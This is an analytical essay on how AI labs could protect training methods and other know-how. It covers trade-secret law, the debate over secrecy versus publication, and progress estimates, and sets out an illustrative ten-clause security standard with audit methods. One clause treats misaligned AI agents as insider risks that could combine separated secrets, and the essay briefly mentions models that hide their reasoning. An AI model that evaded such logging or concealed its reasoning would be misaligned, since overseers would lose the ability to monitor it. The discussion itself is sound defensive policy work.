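| Data | Yes for personal data, under privacy law. Otherwise the EU code requires only checks for tampering | Trade-secret claims for private collections | Text that anyone can collect from the web |
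| Research plans | No specific duty | Trade-secret claims, which can include failed experiments | A general sense of which directions look promising |
| Tacit knowledge | None | Claims over specific secrets, if the lab can prove their use | An employee's general skill and experience |

Older data protection law covers some of a lab's data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to take appropriate measures to secure personal data, which text collected from the web usually contains. A lab may therefore have a stronger legal duty to protect scraped web pages than to protect the training methods that make them useful.

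Trade-secret remedies also go to the lab, while some of the harms that worry governments would fall on other people. If a foreign state used a stolen training method to build a dangerous model, the lab could sue for its lost business, provided it could find someone to sue. The people the model endangered would have no claim under trade-secret law, and the lab might have met all its legal duties.

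## Should training methods be kept secret at all?

The law mostly leaves each lab to decide whether to guard its training methods. Some people think leaked methods could cost the United States its lead in AI. Others think secrecy slows science, hides safety problems and protects companies more than the public. They disagree partly about how much a method is worth to a thief and how long it would stay secret if no one stole it.

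### The argument for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned the company about spies, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that labs must guard "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. He considered the secrets more urgent. Among weights, he worried most about those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. No lab had built AGI, but labs were already working out how to, so a thief could take the methods years before the weights existed.

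Aschenbrenner expected better methods to cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, with further gains on top. He thought that if American labs kept their methods secret until AGI, the advantage could easily be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he estimated that US chip export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also expected labs to run short of training text, and thought a rival without the new methods for overcoming that shortage would be stuck no matter how many chips it had.

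Strict security also slows research, which Aschenbrenner treats as a collective action problem. A lab that slows down by 10 percent alone may fall behind its competitors, but the country gains if every lab accepts the same slowdown and keeps its secrets. He thinks a lead of one or two years, unlike one of only a month or two, would give developers time to make AGI safe.

Aschenbrenner's historical example dates from the autumn of 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. After repeated appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi did not publish the result. A few months later in Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published figure to check against and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. The example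 shows that withholding one result can misdirect a rival, but it is harder to keep results from AI labs because they hire one another's staff and can study one another's products.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no publicly known leak shows a Chinese lab using a major method stolen from an American one. This doesn't prove him wrong, because a successful theft might leave no public trace.

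### How fast do methods improve?

RAND's eight-month halving time, equivalent to a nearly threefold gain each year, comes from a 2024 study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of roughly two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study, and says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If these estimates are right, better methods account for a large share of progress, though probably less than half.

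Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6. But the third family alone would give a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

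MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate is based on models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which probably inflates it.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, reviews the published estimates, including some by its own author, and settles on about 10 times a year. It gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

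| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, from a 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, as updated by Epoch AI |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Pretraining and post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | Not a statistical interval |
| Epoch AI | All training | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

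Nearly all estimates show fast progress, but the rate is uncertain by a factor of several. The estimates also don't show how much of the progress came from secret techniques. Epoch AI's author thinks much of it may come from better data, including text written by a larger model to train a smaller one. RAND's insight levels exclude raw datasets, so a lab could protect its methods at ISL4 and still lose data that may account for some of the progress.

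### Does a stolen method help a rival short of chips?

Many methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained small language models with and without recent techniques. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. The biggest saving came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, with the transformer. By Epoch AI's reading, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. A developer with 30 times the compute therefore got about four times the benefit from the same idea.

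These experiments used models of up to 29 million weights, so the conclusions about frontier models rest on extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times larger. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar view from a slightly larger experiment. Three techniques that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a model of 165 million weights by a factor of 3.5, while techniques that need scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

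On this evidence, a small group that steals a pretraining method will usually gain much less than a large company would. Post-training methods may be an exception because they can be applied to free open-weight models, but neither team tested them.

A rival with fewer chips than OpenAI can still have plenty. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800s, which were made to comply with US export controls. Meta used about 30.8 million processor-hours on the more powerful H100 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of methods making up for weak hardware, but also note that its reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and that analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million. DeepSeek is evidence of how much good methods can help a company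 of that size, but not of theft.

Chip shortages could make stolen training methods more valuable to a rival company. Josephson argues that export controls slow rivals partly because the most important methods need large experiments to find and confirm. A company that steals a method already tested at scale can skip those experiments and save its chips for the final training run.

Keeping methods secret probably delays rivals without stopping them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets who eventually catch up because hardware and methods improve for everyone. The paper acknowledges that leading companies may keep their innovations to themselves, which would slow smaller developers down, but they still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared.

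### How soon would others find it anyway?

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier was moving 0.55 units a year, so the gap amounted to a little over four months of progress. Early in 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that many users compared to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 within a week of its launch, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. The article added that nothing suggested Z.ai had copied Opus 4.6.

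Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* guesses that inside access to an AI company is about as useful as seeing all the semi-public information, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. Company staff whom the author asked gave a similar median answer. The guess concerns what helps a safety researcher understand the field, though, and a competitor who wants working code might gain more.

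The next table converts a lead in methods into its equivalent in compute. It assumes that methods improve at a steady rate and that the thief gets everything the leader knows.

| Lead in methods | Worth at 3 times a year | Worth at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times the compute | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 100 times |

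Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times requires a lead of one to two years at the faster rate, or two to four years at the slower one. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the top companies are only months apart, so stealing from one another would help the thief perhaps as much as doubling its compute, or less. That could still save a large developer billions of dollars. A country or company that was years behind would gain far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues probably have that kind of thief in mind when they write that theft could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries".

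Two labs that perform equally well may know different things. One may have better data and the other a better training method, and someone who stole from both could overtake them. An average also hides rare breakthroughs. If a lab found something as important as the transformer and told nobody, its competitors might need years to find it, and they couldn't learn where to look from benchmark scores.

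Staff also carry methods from one lab to another, usually lawfully. The Information (2026) reported in June that Noam Shazeer, whose research underpinned the generative AI boom, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes constant moves like his and the institutional knowledge that labs lose as a result.

### What a released product gives away

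Outsiders have worked out some design details of closed models through ordinary customer access. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* describes a team that recovered the width of several closed models, which is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each word or piece of a word. The team estimated that recovering one whole layer of weights from gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

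Knowing a model's width is far from knowing how to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that outsiders might also partly infer an architecture from benchmark results, answers and response times. A lab gains little from guarding what its customers can see, but it may gain a lot from guarding the settings, data and failed attempts behind the model.

Competitors also learn from a product that something is possible. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months of its release. Epoch AI's author finds this less surprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on a stronger model's answers. It would then have gained much of the benefit of OpenAI's method without learning it.

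### The argument for publishing

Google published the transformer in 2017, and today's large language models descend from it. If Google had kept it secret, the field would probably have moved more slowly, and university researchers could not have studied the design that most of the industry now uses. But companies draw a different lesson from the paper, which the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calls a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid for it (许 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper).

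Bothe's mistake also shows how secrecy harms science, because a published result would have exposed his measurement error. Secrecy likewise stops a lab's allies from checking their work, including academics and, if they can't see the relevant experiment, the lab's own safety reviewers.

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematics, notes that reports of AI-made proofs often leave out the exact model, the prompts, and the software that ran the model. The author fears that prompting could become a "secret art", like the solution to the cubic equation, which mathematicians hid in the sixteenth century. He praises the team that used AI to prove the cycle double cover conjecture because it published its whole two-page prompt. Other mathematicians could see that the prompt assigned several AI agents to different approaches and had others look for errors. Under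 RAND's definition, a prompting technique like this could count as an algorithmic insight.

Publication also lets outsiders test a company's safety claims. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research practices, was an early critic of Theranos, a blood-testing company that made claims without published evidence and turned out to be a fraud. He now asks how anyone can judge AI companies' claims without a scientific record. But outsiders can test many safety claims without the training method if they have access to the model, the test questions and the results. They need the method mainly when the risk comes from how a lab trained the model, as in the OpenAI researchers' dispute over designs that hide a model's reasoning.

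Critics also object that secrecy concentrates power. Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to be "way ahead" if they kept their methods to themselves, which he considered a benefit. People who distrust those companies, or the government that might direct them, would consider it a harm. If the most valuable methods also work best at large scale, secrecy and money reinforce each other. Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that Andy Konwinski, who co-founded both companies, wants academics to publish more openly in response.

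Publishing training methods also has risks, because it makes them available to careless developers as well as careful ones. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in 许's article, thinks that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

The case for publishing is strongest for methods that make models safer, because every developer's model can do harm and no lab benefits from a rival's accident. But these methods often have other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, also made models much more useful as products. Publishing it early as a safety method would have helped every competitor, while keeping it as a trade secret would have left other developers' models harder to control.

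### What labs already withhold

Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its research, has tightened its rules on publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. Slashdot's excerpt, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), quotes a researcher there who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that staff are not allowed to publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of models. These accounts come from current and former employees.

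Bratton cites a 2026 Stanford report which found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details of the software they use to train their models. In a July 2026 preprint, Ioannidis and his colleagues counted AI companies' papers. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion had never led a paper. AI companies valued above $1 billion led about 0.1 percent of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

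The count overstates the secrecy somewhat. Ioannidis's team looked only at private companies, which excludes Google, and left out the blog posts and technical reports in which many labs now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results.

Published research has become better documented. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 11 years of papers from five leading conferences and describes a trend towards openness that has plateaued. The paper suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to products. A survey of published papers would miss any work they withheld, so the improvement may partly reflect what labs choose to submit.

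Grasso (2026) reports in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that Chinese companies publish more consistently than American ones and that several release their weights. An American academic studying how developers build strong models may therefore learn more from a Chinese company than from an American one.

### Can a lab keep some methods and publish others?

A lab could publish its safety tests and its techniques for monitoring models but withhold the methods for its next training run. It could also delay publication. DeepMind's reported six-month delay is longer than the lead of about four months that Ho and colleagues' figures imply, so competitors may already have something similar by the time a typical paper appears. The lab would then lose little by publishing, and universities would still get the paper.

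This reply depends on labs sorting their methods honestly. DeepMind reportedly also held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper would help a thief build a better model, and both could help customers and safety researchers.

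Safety research is held back in the same way. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former lab employees who say that some safety work stays unpublished or is embargoed for long periods, partly because of public relations. The evidence is limited and anecdotal. The post describes withholding some results as justified, such as those that would help someone cause harm, and also lists more ordinary reasons for not publishing, including lack of time.

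### What a rule for choosing would weigh

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which methods labs should protect, because that depends on questions outside the scope of their report: whether the method enables harm, whether others are likely to discover it, who the competitors are, and how fast AI should advance. They call the broader question of whether to spread or control methods "highly contested" and expect the answer to change as AI systems gain new abilities.

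Taking no side is reasonable for a security report, but it leaves labs without a rule. A rule could weigh four things: the harm a method enables, how likely others are to find it, its shelf life, and its value for safety. Let h be the harm that secrecy prevents each month and s the safety benefit that outsiders lose each month. Let T be the number of months until someone else finds the method or a better one replaces it, and c the cost of protecting it, including lost research time. Secrecy is then worthwhile if

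(h − s) × T > c

If the safety value is greater than the harm, the left side is negative and the lab should publish no matter how long the method would stay secret. Otherwise, the decision depends on that time. Suppose h is 10, s is 2 and c is 20, in any common unit. A method that others will find in two months gives 16, which is less than c, so it isn't worth protecting. One that would stay secret for a year gives 96, which is more than c, so it is worth protecting.

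The table applies this to four invented methods.

| Method | Harm if it spreads | Time before others have it | Safety value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap training step that gives public models expert weapons knowledge | Very high, since small groups could use it | Uncertain | Low | Keep secret |
| A recipe that halves the cost of very large training runs | Mostly through rivals with large data centres | Months | Low | Keep secret, then publish |
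| A test for models that hide their reasoning | Low | Months or years | High | Publish |
| A technique that makes models follow instructions better | Moderate, since it improves harmful models too | Months | High | Disputed |

Nobody can measure h or s well, and two careful people could disagree about which is larger for the last method in the table. The formula also treats harm as constant, but a method might be harmless until models reach a certain level of ability, so a lab would have to review its decisions as its models improved.

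The costs and benefits also fall on different people. The lab bears c, while most of h and s falls on the public, and the formula leaves out the lab's commercial profits. A company following its own interests would guard a profitable recipe that poses little danger, and might spend too little on protecting a dangerous technique that earns it nothing.

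## What would a security standard for know-how contain?

A lab that has decided which methods to keep secret needs rules that its staff can follow and an outsider can check. RAND's insight levels supply many of the measures, but each lab has to turn them into its own rules. Two other published schemes cover parts of what a lab knows, one by grading jobs and the other by grading the chance that an attacker learns this month's secrets.

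### The SL5 Task Force's sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that wants labs to be able to reach RAND's top security level, published a first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) includes among a lab's critical assets "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities", along with what goes into the most capable models and what comes out of them. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors, although the standard says that being listed doesn't mean endorsement.

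Under the draft, a lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The level depends on access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure, so a researcher who knows an entire training recipe but never touches the finished model could get a low level. The task force defines the levels fully in a separate document, which may cover such cases.

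On Hacker News, a user called luiscosio, who says he helped develop the levels, described them differently. His username matches the name of one of the draft's co-authors, Luis Cosio. He wrote that the labels go on assets such as weights, training data, test sets and tools for AI agents, and that each label determines who has access and what the lab logs. A forum comment carries less weight than the published draft, but this one suggests that the draft needs both labels for insights, so that a lab knows what to protect, and grades for jobs, so that it knows who may see them.

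The draft would protect methods considerably in practice, because it puts all model development on a network with no outside connection, inside hardened rooms without windows or wireless devices. The strictest rules apply to the weights, which stay in separate enclaves where only tested and signed code can run. Research experiments run on the wider isolated network. How much of the US government's standard for secure rooms a lab must follow also depends on whether it is worried only about stolen weights or also about stolen methods.

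Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and vetting programmes. It has little on everyday habits like conference talks, which are among the easiest ways for a method to leak.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published in April 2025. It defined five "secrets security levels" more than a year before RAND published its insight levels. The levels use RAND's five grades of attacker but set a numerical target. A lab ranks everything it learned in the past month by usefulness and takes the top 10 kilobytes of plain text. It reaches a given level if there is a 95 percent chance that an attacker of that grade gets no more than 1 kilobyte of that text, or about 170 words.

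This definition accounts for how small a valuable secret can be. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, imply a ratio of two billion.

He also estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad enough access to leak recent secrets in 2024, and that 2,000 would through 2026. He assumed that 0.5 percent of them were passing information to the other side, rising to 1 percent, or 20 people, in 2026. The starting rate is roughly the share of spies he cites among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The later figures are his own judgement, and no lab has confirmed any of them.

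Dean defined the levels for a forecast, so they contain no controls. They also cover only secrets from the past month, so a lab could keep its level even if someone stole an entire three-month-old recipe that was still valuable. Somebody would have to rank the secrets to apply the levels, and two researchers might disagree about which 10 kilobytes matter most.

### A draft in ten clauses

The ten clauses below are illustrative and have no official standing. They combine measures from RAND and the task force with some original ones, which a later table identifies. The task force wrote its measures as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. A real standard could do the same, so that labs already using the catalogue would need to adopt only the additions.

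> **Clause 1 (Scope)** The standard covers model weights, training code, methods, selected and cleaned datasets, research plans, records of failed experiments, and conversations about any of these. The lab publishes this list and the number of items under each label.

Publishing the list and the numbers would show how much of its work a lab protects, which a RAND level alone doesn't show. A spy would gain little from learning that a company has 40 restricted methods. The clause names failed experiments and cleaned datasets because RAND's definition doesn't make clear whether it covers them.

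Clause 2 would require the lab to keep a register of its insights, giving each a codename, one named owner and one of three labels: internal, restricted or compartmented. The label would apply to the insight in every form, including speech.

A lab has to label ideas as well as files. Otherwise, an engineer could read a restricted memo and explain it in an open chat channel without breaking a rule. Each insight has an owner, who decides who needs to know it and is responsible if the label is wrong. The register of insights would itself be a valuable target, so the lab should store the codenames separately from the descriptions.

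Owners have a reason to label too much, because nobody blames them for caution. Clause 10 limits this by making them renew each label.

> **Clause 3: Numbers.** For each compartmented insight, the owner sets a maximum number of people who may know all of it. The count includes everyone who has had access since the insight was labeled. The owner gives written reasons for any increase.

Counting only current members would miss much of the risk. Suppose a group has 20 members and replaces five of them a year. After four years, 40 people know the method, and half of them work elsewhere in the company or for someone else.

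If 1 percent of people are compromised, as Dean assumes, a group of 200 has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one compromised person, and a group of 20 has an 18 percent chance. The clause leaves the group's size to the owner because some methods need many more engineers than others.

> **Clause 4. Speech, screens and meetings.** Staff discuss compartmented insights only in listed rooms, without personal devices. Security staff check the rooms at irregular intervals and before planned meetings. Recordings, transcripts and photographs of whiteboards carry the meeting's label.

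Most of this clause comes from RAND's fourth level, but a lab could start by listing an ordinary meeting room with a lock, an entry log and a screen that can't be seen from the corridor. The clause includes a rule on transcripts because many companies now let software transcribe their meetings, which turns a conversation heard by only six people into a searchable file, possibly on a supplier's servers.

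> Clause 5 covers vetting, travel and departure. The lab vets people according to the most sensitive insight they know and repeats the check at least every 18 months. Vetted people report foreign travel and suspicious approaches. When someone leaves, the lab closes all their accounts within one hour and interviews them about what remains confidential.

The 18-month interval comes from the task force's draft, which shortens it to 13 months for SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues would have all staff fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab would also interview the person and their referees. Their scheme bases the depth of these checks on model access, whereas the clause bases it on knowledge, so the clause would cover the researcher with the recipe. The one-hour limit is an arbitrary but measurable target.

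NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, says that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, and that searching personnel records for these signs raises privacy concerns. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a colleague who takes over someone's work may notice something odd. Rotation also lets more people learn the secret, which conflicts with clause 3, so for compartmented work the person taking over should come from inside the group.

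> **Clause 6. Suppliers.** The lab lists every supplier and connected application that can read restricted material, and what each can read. Suppliers accept the same rules and impose them on their subcontractors. The lab disconnects anything that is not on the list.

The task force's draft already passes security duties down to subcontractors and gives outside developers a sensitivity level. A know-how standard also has to cover companies that supply data. For example, a contractor might pay experts to write and grade answers for post-training. The grading instructions show which behaviour the lab rewards and which weaknesses it is trying to fix, and hundreds of temporary workers may read them. A lab could split the work among several contractors, but it would then have more suppliers to check.

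> **Clause 7: AI agents.** An agent may read only what the person instructing it may read. Its output takes the highest label of anything it has read, and the lab logs the agent's searches.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. It uses a US government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agent can be an insider risk without bad intentions. For example, an agent that summarises two teams' work for a manager can combine secrets that the lab deliberately kept separate. The rule on output covers this case by giving the summary the stricter of the two teams' labels.

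The task force also treats misaligned AI as a form of insider threat, but Thiergart and colleagues left specific measures against it to later versions. Agents are easier to control than people in one respect, since a lab can delete an agent's working notes. The lab loses that advantage if it trains a new model on those notes.

> Clause 8 covers publication. Staff submit papers, talks and posts about restricted work for review. The reviewer answers within ten working days, gives reasons for any refusal, and may not refuse because a result embarrasses the company.

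If reviewers have no deadline and don't have to give reasons, a review can turn into a general ban. The rule on embarrassment is there because Google DeepMind reportedly held back unflattering comparisons. A reviewer could still disguise embarrassment as a security concern, so the lab should let authors appeal to someone outside the product team.

> **Clause 9 (safety reports).** To report a risk, any employee may show labelled material to the internal safety team, the appointed auditor or a public authority without the owner's consent. The lab may not treat this as a leak, and it must give written reasons if it disciplines anyone who has made such a report.

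Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in ISL2 as a security measure, alongside staff training and exit procedures, because colleagues are often the first to notice careless practices. The clause goes further by allowing safety reports to cover work inside the compartments. US trade-secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but it doesn't protect reports of a model design that is dangerous but legal.

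The clause would not have settled the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI fired, because the company suspected them of sharing information with an outside researcher who held no official role. But it would have given them a route for disclosure that the company had agreed to in advance.

> **Clause 10. Expiry**
>
> Each label lapses after 12 months unless the owner renews it in writing. An insight whose label has lapsed drops to "internal" and stays under ordinary confidentiality rules.

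Without an expiry clause, the register of labelled insights only grows. A lab that labels ten insights a month has 360 after three years. If labels expire after a year and their owners renew none, the lab never has more than about 120 to protect. Departing employees would also know when their special obligations end.

When a label lapses, the lab doesn't have to publish the technique, and the ordinary confidentiality rules help preserve its trade-secret claim. If a technique helps people build weapons, owners would probably keep renewing its label for as long as the technique works.

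### How could anyone check?

An inspector can't count the copies of an idea the way they can count the copies of a weights file on a lab's own systems. Checks on know-how therefore have to test how people and systems behave, and each test misses something.

In a staged elicitation test, a hired tester poses as a recruiter or a friendly researcher and tries to draw out a labelled secret. The lab records how many people disclose something and how many report the approach. If 30 people take part and none disclose anything, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, or 28 people in a staff of 300. A rate that high would produce no disclosures in 30 tests about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 tests without a disclosure. If the lab punishes people who fail, staff may hide real approaches.

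Marked documents work like RAND's canary traps, where each person gets a slightly different copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its holder. Varying five small details, with two versions of each, is enough to make 32 distinct copies. However, a leaked copy may have been taken by a thief who got into the holder's account. A leaker can also remove the marks by paraphrasing the document, and two people can find them by comparing their copies. A year without a marked copy appearing is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

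An auditor can also sample the access log and check whether the person in each sampled entry had a reason to open the file. If 1 percent of entries are improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Sampling therefore works well for detecting routine carelessness, but it is unlikely to catch a single theft. If only one entry in a log of 100,000 is a theft, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

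The time it takes to revoke access is easier to measure. The auditor picks several people who left recently and measures how long after each departure the person's last account closed. If nine accounts close within an hour but a login to a supplier's transcription tool works for another three weeks, the result is three weeks. RAND's third level would shorten this time by granting privileged access only for as long as a task needs it. But the measure doesn't cover what people copied before they resigned or what they remember.

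An independent audit can combine these checks. The auditor picks an insight from the register, reads its access list and asks a few people who aren't on it what they know about the insight. To find insights the lab never registered, the auditor could ask the developers of a recent model which methods improved it, then check whether those methods are in the register. An audit like this requires showing secrets to another outsider, and labs have already withheld model architectures from safety evaluators.

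Thiergart and colleagues let a lab's own security chief or site manager certify its secure rooms, and they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The same question applies if labs certify their own compliance with a know-how standard.

Dean's definition suggests a more direct test. Each month the lab writes down its ten most important kilobytes, and a hired team tries to steal them. The score is how much of the text the team recovers.

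Proving a 95 percent success rate this way would be expensive. A lab would need 59 failed attacks in a row to be 95 percent confident that it stops at least 95 percent of them. With RAND's maximum budgets, that would cost:

| Attacker | Budget for one attempt | Cost of 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OC2, a professional working alone | $10,000 | $590,000 |
| OC3, a criminal group | $1 million | $59 million |
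| OC4, a leading state-backed group | $10 million | $590 million |

A lab could afford the first of these. For stronger attackers, a few attempts could reveal weaknesses but not prove that the lab had reached the level. Hired testers also can't blackmail staff or break the law as a real spy might. Another drawback is that the list of the ten best kilobytes would be the most valuable document in the company.

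### One recipe and two incidents

Suppose a lab finds a recipe that halves the cost of training. The recipe's owner registers it under a codename, labels it compartmented and allows 20 people to know all of it. Only their accounts can open the configuration file, and each of them has a marked copy of the memo. If an engineer on another team asks the coding assistant about the recipe, the engineer gets no information.

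In the fourth month, one of the 20 joins a competitor. The lab closes his accounts in 40 minutes and reminds him what remains confidential. At his new job, he hears a colleague propose an experiment that he knows will fail, and he says he wouldn't bother. He has copied no file and named no method, but he has saved his new employer weeks of work. Some of the know-how has left the lab even though every clause worked as written. At best, the draft can keep the number of people in his position small.

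The draft also does not cover the executives who approve the computing budget. They may not know the settings, but they know that training now costs half as much, and a competitor who learned only that would have reason to keep looking.

The recorder in OpenAI's conference room is a harder test of clause 4. If the company had listed the room, security staff would have checked it before planned meetings and might have found the device before it recorded much. An entry log would have shown who had been inside. But the clause relies on people to leave their own devices outside, so someone entitled to attend could carry in a recorder unless the lab searched people at the door. Clause 1 also leaves out some of what the company discussed there, such as business development and briefings for officials.

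Cathedral's route into Anthropic is a test case for clauses 4 and 6. An up-to-date list of connected applications would have shown which outside products could read staff messages. A label would have kept transcripts of restricted meetings out of general business software. Neither clause would have removed the flaws in the suppliers' products, so Cathedral's agents could still have got in and read whatever staff had written in ordinary chat.

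They would also have found details of salaries and job offers, which clause 1 doesn't cover because they aren't know-how. Those details could still help an intelligence service decide which researchers to approach and how much to offer, so a lab should give personnel records at least the "restricted" label.

### What a lab can do alone

The next table shows where each clause comes from and where a lab would need outside help. "Original" marks wording or ideas that go beyond the published measures.

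| Clause | Origin | What a lab can do alone | Where it needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Task force's asset list. Failed experiments and published totals are original | All of it | Common definitions, so that totals are comparable |
| 2. Owners and labels | RAND's labels and codewords. The rule for speech is original | All of it | None |
| 3. Numbers | RAND's compartments. The lifetime count is original | All of it | None |
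| 4. Speech and meetings | RAND. The rule for transcripts is original | Locked rooms, checks, device bans | Defences against a state's listening equipment |
| 5. Vetting and departure | Task force and RAND. Vetting by knowledge is original | Interviews, lawful checks, closing accounts | Intelligence on applicants |
| 6. Suppliers | Task force and RAND. The list of applications is original | Lists, contracts, disconnection | Warnings about suppliers that a state has compromised |
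| 7. AI agents | Mostly original | All of it for its own agents | None |
| 8. Publication | RAND. The deadline and the limits on refusal are original | All of it | None |
| 9. Safety reports | RAND's whistleblower measure. Access to compartments is original | Internal channels, an auditor | A public authority able to receive secrets, and legal protection |
| 10. Expiry | Original | All of it | None |

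RAND's measures also include marked documents and separate assessments of each compartment. The staged elicitation tests, the sample sizes and the scored attack based on Dean's definition are original, and no lab has reported trying this combination.

The lack of government help matters most for vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest three ways around this limit: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. They are also unsure how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equal standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring their scheme needs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would work on personnel security alongside hardware and software.

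A lab might hesitate to accept the vetting help the US government offered in June 2026. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month. A lab that relied on the government to vet its staff could find it harder to resist such a rule later, and could then lose many of the researchers whose knowledge it was trying to protect.
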